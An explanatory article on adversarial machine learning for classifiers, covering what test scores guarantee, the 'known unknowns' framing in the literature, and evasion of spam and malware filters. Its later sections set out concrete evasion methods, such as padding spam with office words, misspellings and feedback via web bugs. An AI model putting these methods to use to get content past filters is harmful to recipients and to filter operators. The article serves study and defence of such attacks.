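# Adversarial machine learning for classifiers trained on labelled examples, and the "known knowns" framing

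## What a test score says about a classifier trained on labelled examples

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning systems fail when someone deliberately chooses their inputs, or tampers with their training data, to make them fail. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are functions fitted to data that assign each input one of a set of labels. For example, a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a car's vision system tells stop signs from yield signs. Formal work began in 2004 with spam filters. It grew quickly in the 2010s, after researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could change the label given by a deep neural network, the kind of large, layered classifier used in modern image recognition. Some authors describe the problem using the terms "known knowns" and "unknown unknowns", which Donald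 Rumsfeld made famous as US defense secretary, but they differ in how they apply these terms to the cases a system's builders have or have not checked.

Classifiers that fail like this often have excellent test scores. This is possible because of what the score measures, which depends on how people train and test a classifier.

### A small spam filter

A classifier is trained on a set of labelled examples, each an input paired with the answer the classifier should give. For a spam filter, the inputs are emails and the labels are "spam" and "legitimate". Designers first turn each email into features, which are numbers that describe it. In the simplest scheme, each feature stands for one word and equals 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not.

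Consider a filter with five such features. Each word has a weight, and a constant applies to every message.

| Feature | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| free | +2.0 |
| winner | +1.5 |
| meeting | −1.2 |
| agenda | −1.0 |
| minutes | −0.8 |
| (constant) | −1.0 |

The filter adds the constant to the weights of the words it finds and labels the message spam if the total is above zero. A message with "free" and "winner" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, so the filter labels it spam. One with "free" and "meeting" scores 2.0 − 1.2 − 1.0 = −0.2 and gets through. A message with none of the five words scores −1.0 and also gets through. Five yes-or-no features allow only 32 different inputs, and the filter labels 10 of them spam.

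Real filters have worked in much the same way. The naive Bayes filter that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) study in *Adversarial Classification* adds up one contribution per feature and compares the total with a threshold. Each contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of the feature value's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Read this way, a weight of +2.0 for "free" means that the word is roughly e^2.0, or 7.4, times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, provided it is fairly rare in both.

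The points where the score equals zero form the decision boundary, which separates the inputs the classifier labels spam from those it labels legitimate. The filter is called linear because this boundary is a straight line with two features, and a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent with more. Deep networks have curved, more complicated boundaries. In either case, the learned boundary only approximates the true one. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) attributes this to small samples, families of functions too limited to match the true boundary, and imperfect optimisation. The classifier mislabels inputs that fall between the two boundaries.

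### Training and the gradient

Training sets a classifier's weights using a loss, which measures how bad an answer is. The simplest, zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average over a set of examples is the error rate. Other losses reflect how serious each error is. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3 million Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. At those prices the alarm should ring whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500, even though most of its alarms may then be false.

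Training then means searching for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Zero-one loss is a poor guide for that search because a slight change to one weight usually changes no answers, so the average stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Finding the linear rule with the fewest training errors is also NP-hard, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Practitioners therefore minimise a smoother loss, such as the hinge loss, max(1 − y·s, 0), where s is the score and y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The hinge loss is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way.

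With a loss like this, calculus supplies the direction. The gradient is a list of rates of change, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a little way against its entry in the list lowers the loss. Suppose the filter's engineers add one more training example, a spam message containing "winner" and "meeting". It scores 1.5 − 1.2 − 1.0 = −0.7, which is wrong, and its hinge loss is 1.7. The gradient is −1 for "winner", for "meeting" and for the constant, and 0 for the words that do not occur. A step of size 0.1 changes those three numbers to +1.6, −1.1 and −0.9. The message now scores −0.4, with a loss of 1.4. The filter still gets it wrong, though by less, and the step may have spoiled its answer on some other message. Training a large network takes an enormous number of such steps, on examples picked at random. (The filter in the table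 is the one from before this step.)

The logistic loss, another common stand-in, comes with a formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), that turns a score s into a probability. A score of 2.5 becomes 92%. This "confidence" grows with the score, whether or not the input resembles anything in the training data.

Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights and lower the loss on fixed examples. Lecture notes from MIT contrast this with an attack, which keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the input and raise the loss. For a linear filter, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights, so anyone who knows the weights knows which words raise or lower a message's score.

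### Held-out examples and Hoeffding's bound

A low training loss does not show that a classifier will do well on new examples. In Seldin's example, a rule must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the training set is a random sample of n. A rule that memorises the sample makes no training errors. It can only guess for the remaining students, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected error over all students is at least 25%.

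The remedy is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count the classifier's errors on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The error rate on this test set estimates the true error, which is the probability that the classifier mislabels a new example from the same source. The estimate is unbiased if engineers fix the classifier before testing it, because the classifier then has no more connection with the test examples than with any other new ones.

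That argument assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the inputs the classifier receives in use are all independent random draws from one distribution, meaning a single source that produces each kind of input with a fixed probability. Statisticians call such draws "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Conveniently, the argument doesn't require anyone to know what the distribution is, but nobody can fully check the assumption. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent draws from the distribution the theory's "only unverifiable assumption".

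If the assumption holds, each test example is like the flip of a biased coin that comes up "error" with a probability equal to the true error. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the observed share of errors is likely to mislead. For n test examples and any small probability δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

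Suppose a filter mislabels 200 of 10,000 held-out messages, a test error of 2%, and we want 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0. Dividing by 20,000, twice the number of messages, gives 0.00015, and the square root of that is about 0.012, or 1.2%. Adding this to the test error gives a bound of about 3.2% on the true error, with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure. If engineers drew many test sets of this size, the bound would fail for at most about one in twenty of them.

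Many popular test sets contain 10,000 examples, according to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. Adding examples narrows the margin slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. The formula also overstates the margin when errors are rare. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which Langford recommends, lowers the bound for the same 200 errors to about 2.25%. Even if the filter had made no errors on the 10,000 messages, Langford's formula for that case, ln(1/δ)/n, would still allow a true error rate of up to 0.03%, or up to 300 mistakes a day for a provider that handles a million messages daily.

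### What the bound presupposes

The inequality is a theorem, so any doubt about the 3.2% is a doubt about whether its conditions hold.

The classifier has to be settled before anyone consults the test examples. Seldin stresses that calling some data a test set does not make it one. If an engineer dislikes one method's test score, tries a neural network and keeps it because it scored better, the test set has been used to choose the classifier, and the network's score is biased upward. The effect is modest when the engineer fixes all the candidates in advance. With 1,000 of them, the margin of error on 10,000 examples grows from 1.2 to about 2.2 percentage points. The effect can be much worse when each new candidate builds on the scores of earlier ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a possible bias on the order of √(k/n) for k classifiers and n examples, which for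 the same numbers is around 30 points. An experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) produced misleading scores with an ordinary procedure, using the same held-out set to find variables that correlated with the label and then to score the resulting classifier. Still, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* also points to replication studies in which popular benchmarks stayed useful after years of reuse, so the problem looks manageable in practice.

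The test examples also have to be independent of one another. Langford gives the example of weather forecasting, where this assumption is reasonable for days that are far apart but less so for neighbouring days. Spam is also a problem for this assumption because it arrives in campaigns of similar messages. If a test set of 10,000 messages consisted of 50 near-copies of each of 200 originals, it would carry about as much information as 200 messages, and the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points instead of about 1.

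How well a test score predicts performance also depends on how closely the test examples match the inputs in actual use. Seldin mentions language models trained on The Wall Street Journal and applied to Twitter, and Goodfellow and co-authors mention a change of camera. Mądry and Kolter, in the tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, state flatly that the two distributions differ in reality. Such changes are not meant to confuse the classifier. Engineers can collect and label a sample from the new source and test again, and the bound then applies to that source.

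That repair stops working when future inputs depend on the classifier itself, which is the condition that matters most here. This can happen without malice. Seldin describes forecasts of congestion on a network link that become invalid once operators use them to reroute traffic. Spammers create the dependence deliberately. Dalvi and colleagues recount how spammers learned to fool early filters by inserting words typical of legitimate mail and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. They also explain that existing methods for drifting data didn't solve the problem, because those methods let the source change over time but not as a function of the classifier. A filter's engineers can gather last month's spam, retrain, and obtain a valid new score for mail like last month's, but senders adjust once the new filter is released. The 3.2% applies to the mail that would arrive if nobody were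 reacting to the filter.

### Rare errors and absent errors

Even when every condition holds, a test score is an average that weights each possible input by how often it occurs. A classifier could therefore mislabel all the inputs that almost never occur, and its test error would barely change.

Most possible inputs are such inputs. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, uses images of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey, which allows more than 10^1,888 different images. Its test set contains 10,000. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, or about 13 errors, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the benchmark is now considered essentially "solved". This accuracy is good evidence that the classifier rarely errs on digits that people wrote in the ordinary way. It doesn't measure how many nearly identical images the classifier gets wrong, or how much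 work it would take to find one.

A low test error bounds how often a classifier errs on inputs drawn from the training distribution, but errors can still be plentiful and easy to find. A region of errors may be so thin that random draws from that distribution land in it once in a billion tries, yet lie so close to most ordinary inputs that a search following the gradient reaches it in a few steps. Goodfellow and co-authors report that standard attacks succeed almost 100% of the time against ordinary classifiers on typical benchmark problems.

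The operator of a spam filter may tolerate one mistake in a thousand. But a spammer needs to find only one message that gets through, and can choose where to look for it. Sending that message to a million people then makes a previously rare error common.

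## Known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Before that message went out, the filter's engineers did not know that it would get through, and they had no reason to ask. Some authors would call the message an "unknown unknown". Machine learning researchers have borrowed this phrase, along with "known known" and "known unknown", from Donald Rumsfeld, but they use the terms in several ways and so classify some of the inputs that matter most here differently.

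### Rumsfeld's distinction

At a Pentagon briefing on February 12, 2002, a journalist asked Rumsfeld whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, since some reports had found no direct link. Rumsfeld said reports that something hasn't happened always interested him, because "there are known knowns. There are things we know we know" (CNN, 2002). He also described known unknowns, which we know we do not know, and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He thought the last category tended to be the difficult one.

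Rumsfeld's memoir, *Known and Unknown*, defines known knowns as facts, rules and laws that we know with certainty, such as that gravity makes objects fall. Known unknowns are gaps in our knowledge that we know exist, such as the exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme, and that we may be able to fill by asking the right questions. Unknown unknowns are gaps that we don't know exist, and his example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. Rumsfeld first heard a version of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both served on a commission on missile threats. Its members worried that some intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it wasn't happening.

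When a test of a classifier finds no errors, the testers may infer that it rarely makes any. Whether that inference is reasonable depends on how they chose the test cases. If a spam filter makes no errors on messages drawn independently at random from ordinary mail, the testers can put a statistical upper bound on its error rate for ordinary mail, but not for messages written to get past it.

Rumsfeld's "we" was the US government, and the things it knew or didn't know were facts about the world. Anyone who applies his terms to machine learning has to specify who knows, which could be the designers or (loosely speaking) the classifier, and what they know, which could be a feature of the world, a class of objects or the answer for one input.

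### Dietterich's three periods

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, applied the terms to the history of artificial intelligence in his 2016 presidential address to the field's main American society, the AAAI. The printed version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), defines known unknowns as uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as the aspects that its models leave out.

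Dietterich calls 1958 to 1984 the period of the known knowns. Researchers worked on theorem proving, chess, checkers and planning in toy worlds made of blocks, all problems where the program had a complete description of its situation. If a chess program hadn't found the best move, that was only because it hadn't finished computing. From about 1980 researchers took on problems such as medical diagnosis, where a program has to infer a hidden disease from symptoms. They listed the uncertain variables, assigned them probabilities and updated these as observations came in. Dietterich calls this the period of the known unknowns. He believed that a third period was beginning, in which systems would have to cope with things nobody had modelled. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, a grant abstract, has the same three stages and describes the first as "deterministic, closed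 worlds".

The periods describe where most of the effort went. The known knowns period begins in 1958, the year Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, an early classifier trained on labelled examples.

Dietterich argues that designers can't avoid unknown unknowns by trying to make the model complete. Nobody can list every condition that must hold for a car to start, such as there being no potato in the tailpipe. A model that covered everything would also need an enormous amount of training data, because a learned model's error grows with its complexity and shrinks with the number of examples.

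The address goes on to list eight ideas for making systems robust. Four concern known unknowns:

- Robust optimisation plans for the worst values that uncertain quantities might take, as if an adversary chose them. The adversary gets a limited budget, because planning against an unlimited one often gives very poor solutions.
- Regularisation penalises complicated classifiers during training. For one kind of linear classifier, this is mathematically equivalent to training against an adversary who can move the training examples by a limited total distance.
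- Risk-sensitive planning maximises the average of, say, the worst 10% of outcomes. This too is equivalent to planning against an adversary, who in this case distorts the probabilities of events by a factor of up to ten over a whole run.
- Robust inference allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

The other four concern unknown unknowns. Before it acts, a system can try to detect that its model doesn't fit. It can use causal models, which carry over to new settings better than correlations do. It can also combine several methods, in case one fails. Dietterich's example is SATzilla, which picks among solvers for logic problems. It solved 92% of a benchmark's problems within the time limit, compared with 80% for the best single solver. Finally, designers can keep expanding the model, though every addition may introduce mistakes.

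The adversary is among the known unknowns in this list because the designer decides in advance what the adversary may change and by how much. Dietterich names cyberattacks as a threat that systems must withstand, but sets them aside to concentrate on errors and gaps in models.

### Where attackers fit

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of adversarial machine learning, write that the field "often deals with *unknown unknowns*". Machine learning was originally developed for closed-world problems, where designers know all the possible situations and actions in advance, so it can deal with known unknowns. In the open world, a classifier may give confident wrong answers on inputs very different from its training data. They compare this to zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws that defenders haven't yet found.

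Biggio and Roli disagree with Dietterich less than they seem to. They add that modelling an attack relies on known unknowns, and that attacks nobody predicted remain unknown. In both accounts, an attack becomes a known unknown when a designer writes down a model of it.

Having an opponent does not by itself create unknown unknowns. Chess programs had opponents throughout the period of the known knowns, but the rules defined every move those opponents could make. Biggio and Roli stress that adversarial learning is not a board game with well-defined rules, and that real attackers' goals may differ from those assumed in a mathematical model.

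Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning to the 2004 spam-filter paper by Dalvi and colleagues, twenty years after the end of Dietterich's first period, that of known knowns. They also mention slightly earlier work in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers. Adversarial machine learning depends on a rule learned from examples that only approximates the right one, and the typical program of the known-knowns period had no such rule.

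Learning theorists were studying malicious data about twenty years before 2004. In 1985 Leslie Valiant considered a learner that receives some of its training examples from a malicious source. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that, to guarantee an error rate of at most ε, a learner generally needs the malicious share of its examples to stay below ε/(1 + ε). To guarantee 1% error, for example, malicious examples must make up slightly less than 1% of the data. In this theory the enemy acts only during training, and the learner's error rate is measured on honest examples from the original source. The work that began in 2004 added attacks on the inputs a classifier receives after training, as well as experiments on practical systems. Although the theory already covered tampering with training data, the earliest such attacks that Biggio and Roli know of date from 2006 to 2010.

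### Known and unknown classes

The terms can also describe classes of objects. Dietterich's team trained a vision system to recognise 54 groups of insects that live in streams, and it did well on a separate test set. But samples from real streams also contain leaves, twigs and other bugs. The system gives every image one of its 54 labels, so it is certain to mislabel a leaf.

Open-set recognition is the study of classifiers that may meet classes absent from their training. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, credit Walter Scheirer, Terrance Boult and their co-workers with first formalising the problem. Taking their cue from Rumsfeld, they sort classes into four kinds:

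| Kind of class | What the designers have during training |
| --- | --- |
| Known known | Labelled examples of the class |
| Known unknown | Examples labelled only as "none of these", such as background images |
| Unknown known | No examples, but a description of the class |
| Unknown unknown | Neither examples nor a description |

One of their illustrations uses digits and letters from two standard datasets. The digits 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 are the known knowns, the letters Z, I, J, Q and U serve as known unknowns, and the other five digits are the unknown unknowns. They also measure how "open" a problem is, with the formula

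openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes) )

With five digits in training and all ten in testing, the formula gives 1 − √(10/15), or about 0.18. It gives 0 when the test contains only the training classes. Calculating it requires knowing how many classes the test contains. The experimenter knows this because they chose the missing digits, which are unknown only to the classifier. For a real stream, nobody could supply the number of classes.

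Other authors define the same four categories differently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses "unknown known" for test images of familiar classes, whereas Geng and colleagues use it for classes that have a description but no examples. Valdenegro-Toro's (2026) lecture notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* set out a matrix of model against world. Known unknowns are the basic open-set setting, in which the model allows for classes outside its training data. Unknown unknowns are gaps of which the model is, in his terms, completely unaware, and open-set recognition covers them only partly because the possible classes are endless. A new digit shown to an open-set classifier is therefore an unknown unknown for Geng and colleagues and a known unknown for Valdenegro-Toro.

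### Confident errors

A classifier's confidence score can also serve as a measure of what it knows. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines known unknowns as unknown inputs that a model cannot predict confidently, and unknown unknowns as inputs from unfamiliar sources or classes, for which the model's predictions are generally overconfident and false.

Using a classifier's confidence score to detect unfamiliar inputs is convenient, because the score comes with every answer, but it can mislead. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-set methods, warns in its abstract that "uncertain is not unknown" and that unfamiliar inputs need not look uncertain. For example, when Dietterich's group tried rejecting images that their insect classifier labelled with low confidence, the best balance they found still rejected 20% of the familiar insects and accepted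 20% of the foreign objects.

Confident errors are also hard to find by sampling. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes classifiers that screen web pages for advertisers who don't want to appear beside hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on each kind of page, inspectors would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page it had missed, and they would also come across about 1,000 false alarms. Checking only low-confidence answers would take less work but would miss the confident errors.

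Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to find pages that the classifier got wrong. Their first version offered one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each error. It worked badly because participants waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Instant feedback from the classifier helped, but participants then mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hateful, because these were easier to find. Some also cheated. In the final version, the researchers set a separate task for each type of error and made the payment proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

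Inspectors also checked a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. The classifier was wrong on 9% of the hate-speech sample and 27% of the players' submissions. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence. The players' errors also seemed to follow patterns, because a new model could learn to tell the missed pages from the false alarms among them.

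Players were looking for failures, so the 27% does not estimate the classifier's error rate. The comparison with sampling also depends on how the sample is designed, and Attenberg and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors would find more errors if they checked more low-confidence pages. The share of errors made with full confidence is stronger evidence, because checking low-confidence pages would miss those errors.

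Google researchers later ran a similar contest for photographs, called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning). Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, define unknown unknowns as examples on which a model is confident but wrong. They include images altered by adversarial noise, but wanted ordinary photographs that people could label reliably. Slides from CATS4ML (2021) list 1.3 million candidate images and 24 target labels. Participants scored when human raters disagreed with the average answer of several models.

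The contest's results were mixed. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten participants submitted 10,668 different image-label pairs. Nineteen raters judged each pair, and another fourteen judged the disputed ones. Fewer than two-thirds of the raters agreed on whether the label applied for 4,104 pairs (38.5%). Of the remaining 6,564, 710 were misclassified by all six models tested and 1,784 by none. These figures count wrong answers regardless of the model's confidence, so the 710 may include some that the organisers' definition would exclude. The models date from 2015 to 2022, and newer ones may well do better.

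The ambiguous pairs raise a separate problem, which is that people don't agree on their labels. Paritosh (2021), in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, argues that test sets contain too few ambiguous examples and that this is itself a source of unknown unknowns. That may be so, but a model can't be confidently wrong about a photograph if there is no agreed right answer.

### Tested cases

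Rumsfeld's terms can also describe what engineers know about a classifier's performance on individual inputs. A known known is an input whose right answer and observed output are both on record. A known unknown is an input that the engineers have singled out but for which they still lack the right answer or the output. An unknown unknown is an input that nobody has thought to try. Attenberg and colleagues come close to this usage at the end of their paper, where they ask how both kinds of unknown might become "known knowns", but they don't define that term.

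A recorded failure is as much a known known as a recorded success. Each record covers one version of the classifier and one exact input. A classifier that always computes the same function will give the same answer to that input every time. Retraining can change the function, so the same answer is no longer guaranteed. In the spam filter described earlier, a single training step changed the constant, which is part of every message's score.

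Engineers could record that filter's output for every possible input, because five yes-or-no features allow only 32 combinations. They still wouldn't have a complete set of known knowns, because they would know how the filter classifies every email but not whether each classification is correct. Many different emails have the same five feature values, and a legitimate note from a school raffle might contain both "free" and "winner".

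### Five inputs, four classifications

These uses can classify the same input differently. Suppose somebody has slightly changed the pixels of one of the insect classifier's training photos so that the classifier calls a stonefly a mayfly, and other researchers have published an attack on a similar classifier, along with the photos they used. Dietterich discusses only the leaf among the five inputs below, and the other entries apply each author's definitions.

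| Input | Dietterich: what the model covers | Geng and colleagues: classes | Attenberg and colleagues: confidence | Tested cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training photo of a stonefly | Known unknown | Known known | Neither kind of unknown, if the answer is right and confident | Known known, once engineers log the output |
| Held-out photo of a stonefly | Known unknown | Known known | Known unknown if unsure, unknown unknown if confident and wrong | Known known after the test |
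| Photo of a leaf | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown | Known unknown if unsure, otherwise unknown unknown | Unknown unknown until somebody thinks of leaves |
| Slightly altered training photo | Known unknown if the designers modelled such changes, otherwise unknown unknown | Known known | Unknown unknown if the wrong answer is confident | Unknown unknown until somebody thinks of such changes |
| Photo of a stonefly from a published attack | Known unknown once the designers model the attack | Known known | Unknown unknown if confident and wrong | Known unknown until engineers try it on this classifier |

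Writers disagree about whether even an ordinary training photo is a "known known". Dietterich reserves the term for worlds that a program can describe completely, which excludes any photo of an insect.

The altered photo is the hardest case to describe in these terms. In the scheme of Geng and colleagues it is a known known because it still shows a stonefly, but their categories describe classes and have no term for what went wrong. It also does not fit well with Biggio and Roli's description of unknown unknowns as inputs largely different from the training data, because its pixels are almost identical to those of a training photo. Biggio and Roli explain such cases separately, by the way a deep network converts an image into a series of internal representations. Two images with nearly equal pixels can have very different representations, and a large enough change can make the altered photo's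 representation indistinguishable from those of another class.

The published attack shows how easily the knower can change from the classifier to people. Attenberg and colleagues define unknown unknowns by the classifier's confidence, which publishing a paper does not change. Yet they also write that finding unknown unknowns turns them into known unknowns, which makes sense only if the knowers are now the people who run the classifier. Valdenegro-Toro makes a similar switch. He explains most of his matrix by what a model is aware of, but says that unknown knowns have more to do with its designer.

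### From tested cases to similar ones

Few people care about the tested cases for their own sake. They test a classifier because they expect it to do equally well on similar inputs. For the stonefly photo, the argument runs as follows:

1. The classifier labelled the original photo correctly.
2. The new photo is similar to the original, meaning that no pixel differs by more than some small amount.
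3. Photos this similar show the same thing, so they have the same right answer.
4. The classifier gives photos this similar the same label.
5. Therefore, the classifier labels the new photo correctly.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first is on record, and anyone can check the second by comparing pixels and the third by looking. The fourth is a claim about how the classifier behaves on untested photos, so no number of successful tests on other photos can prove it. The altered photo satisfies the first three premises but breaks the fourth. Biggio and Roli call the assumption behind the fourth premise smoothness, and say that deep networks for images violate it.

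The spam filter breaks it too. A message whose only listed word is "free" scores 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and the filter correctly labels it spam. Adding the word "meeting" lowers the score to −0.2, so the filter lets the message through, although it is still plainly spam.

If similarity is defined more loosely, the third premise can fail instead. Parrish and colleagues found that the most common reason for errors in CATS4ML was a visual resemblance between the label and the image, as when a model mistakes a bat for a bird. In such cases the classifier wrongly gives similar-looking things the same label. A good classifier has to ignore some differences and respond to others, and the size of a difference doesn't determine which.

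For some classifiers, researchers can repair the argument by proving the fourth premise for every small change to a given photo. It is easier to weaken the premise and claim only that the classifier gives the same label to most photos this similar. Engineers can test that claim by making small random changes to held-out photos and counting the errors. Hoeffding's bound then applies to new photos with the same kind of random change, but not to photos an attacker picks because they are exceptions to the weaker claim.

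## Evasion: changing an input to get the wrong label

An attacker who looks for such exceptions is attempting evasion, which means changing an input after training so that a fixed classifier mislabels it. (Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning.) The changed input must still serve the attacker's purpose. A spammer who deletes the sales pitch may get the message past the filter but gains nothing, and a malicious file must still infect the computer that opens it.

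The example filter scores a message containing "free" and "winner" at 2.5 and blocks it. The sender can paste in words from office mail until the score is no longer above zero:

| Listed words in the message | Score | Filter's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| free, winner | 2.5 | Spam |
| free, winner, meeting | 1.3 | Spam |
| free, winner, meeting, agenda | 0.3 | Spam |
| free, winner, meeting, agenda, minutes | −0.5 | Legitimate |

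The pitch hasn't changed, so the right label is still "spam", but the classifier now labels the message legitimate. A spammer who is also willing to misspell words needs only two changes. Writing "fr3e" for "free" lowers the score by 2.0, and adding "meeting" lowers it by another 1.2, to −0.7.

### Random noise and ordinary drift

Random noise also changes inputs, but it isn't chosen to fool the classifier. If a coin toss decided whether to add each of the three office words, on average only one message in eight would get all three, and the filter would block the rest.

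Drift, an ordinary change in inputs over time, is harder to tell from an attack. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, describe a classifier that detects PDF files carrying malware. It caught 99.9% of the malicious files in a held-out set, but 95.3% of those collected about two months later. This looks like drift, because malware changes for many reasons unrelated to one research group's classifier.

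They also ran the classifier for ten weeks in 2012, retraining it every week on files from the previous four weeks. In one week of October it missed 37% of the malicious files because of a batch of 1,842 files that differed byte by byte but had identical structure. The classifier used only structure, so it made the same mistake on all of them. It detected them once they entered the training data.

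Šrndić and Laskov suspect that somebody used a program to generate the variants. The classifier caught a similar batch of 2,595 files, probably from the same source, which contained eleven more structural elements, most of them strong signs of malware. Somebody designing files to beat this classifier would hardly have added those elements, so the smaller batch probably got past it by luck. We can't tell from the files alone whether this was evasion or drift, because the difference lies in how somebody chose the input.

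### Random words and feedback

In December 2002 Paul Graham, an early champion of statistical spam filters, argued that spammers would struggle to evade these filters by adding innocent words. To outweigh the incriminating words, spammers would need words unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names or terms from work. These words differ from person to person, and a spammer has no way of knowing them.

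John Graham-Cumming tested whether added words could get spam past a filter called POPFile, and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. He describes the tests in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then sent a single user 10,000 messages with random words, each containing a "web bug", a remote image that lets the sender detect when a message has arrived and been opened. He used the added words from each message that got through to train a second filter, which gave him a small set of words that could get spam past the original filter.

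Graham was right that a spammer can't guess a person's vocabulary, but a spammer who gets feedback can learn which words help a message get past the filter. Graham-Cumming thought the attack impractical because an email program that refuses to load remote images cuts off the feedback. That defence only hides the filter's decisions, so the same words would still work for a spammer who found them some other way.

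### A spammer with a budget

In the same year Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest as a game between a naive Bayes filter and a spammer, each with costs and rewards. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, and getting the message through earns a fixed reward. The spammer therefore solves a small optimisation problem for each blocked message:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to the changes lowering the score enough for the message to pass

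The spammer disguises the message if the cheapest disguise that works costs less than the reward, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Finding the cheapest disguise is NP-hard in general, but rounding the scores makes it manageable. When every added word costs the same, the problem is easy, because the spammer can add words starting with the most legitimate-looking and stop when the message passes.

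A filter that knows about this strategy can turn it against the spammer. For each message x′ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages x that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ arrives, given spam) = Σ P(x, given spam), over every x that the spammer changes into x′

This sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. In the example filter, a spammer who can only add words, and is willing to add three, will turn every spam message containing "free" and "winner" into one containing all five listed words. Few legitimate messages contain all five, so a filter designed to account for this disguise can treat the combination as a sign of spam, even though its score is −0.5.

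Dalvi and colleagues tried both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. They set the reward at 20 and deducted 1 for each added word. In the results below, blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the filter that expects disguises |
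| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

With 20 added words, every spam message got past the ordinary filter. The filter that accounted for disguises did about as well as if there had been no attack. It also blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages. Accounting for disguises helped avoid these mistakes because, if spammers disguise their messages, an undisguised message that looks a little like spam is less likely to come from a spammer.

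The drop from 481 misses to 93 is impressive, but the test strongly favoured the filter. The filter was given the spammer's exact method and costs, although real spammers don't publish their costs, and the spammer believed the filter was still the ordinary one. The ordinary filter's collapse is stronger evidence, although it also assumes a spammer who knows every weight.

### How many words and how many queries

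Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek dropped that assumption in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) and asked how much a spammer could learn from outside. They trained two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter had nearly 290,000 features. Both add up weights and compare the total with a threshold, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are chosen to separate the two classes as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes, and measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

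Adding random dictionary words to spam messages made them look more like spam. Most email was already spam by then, and much of it contained random words. Adding words common in ordinary English worked, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. The best method without feedback was to add words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. Anyone can find such words using public collections.

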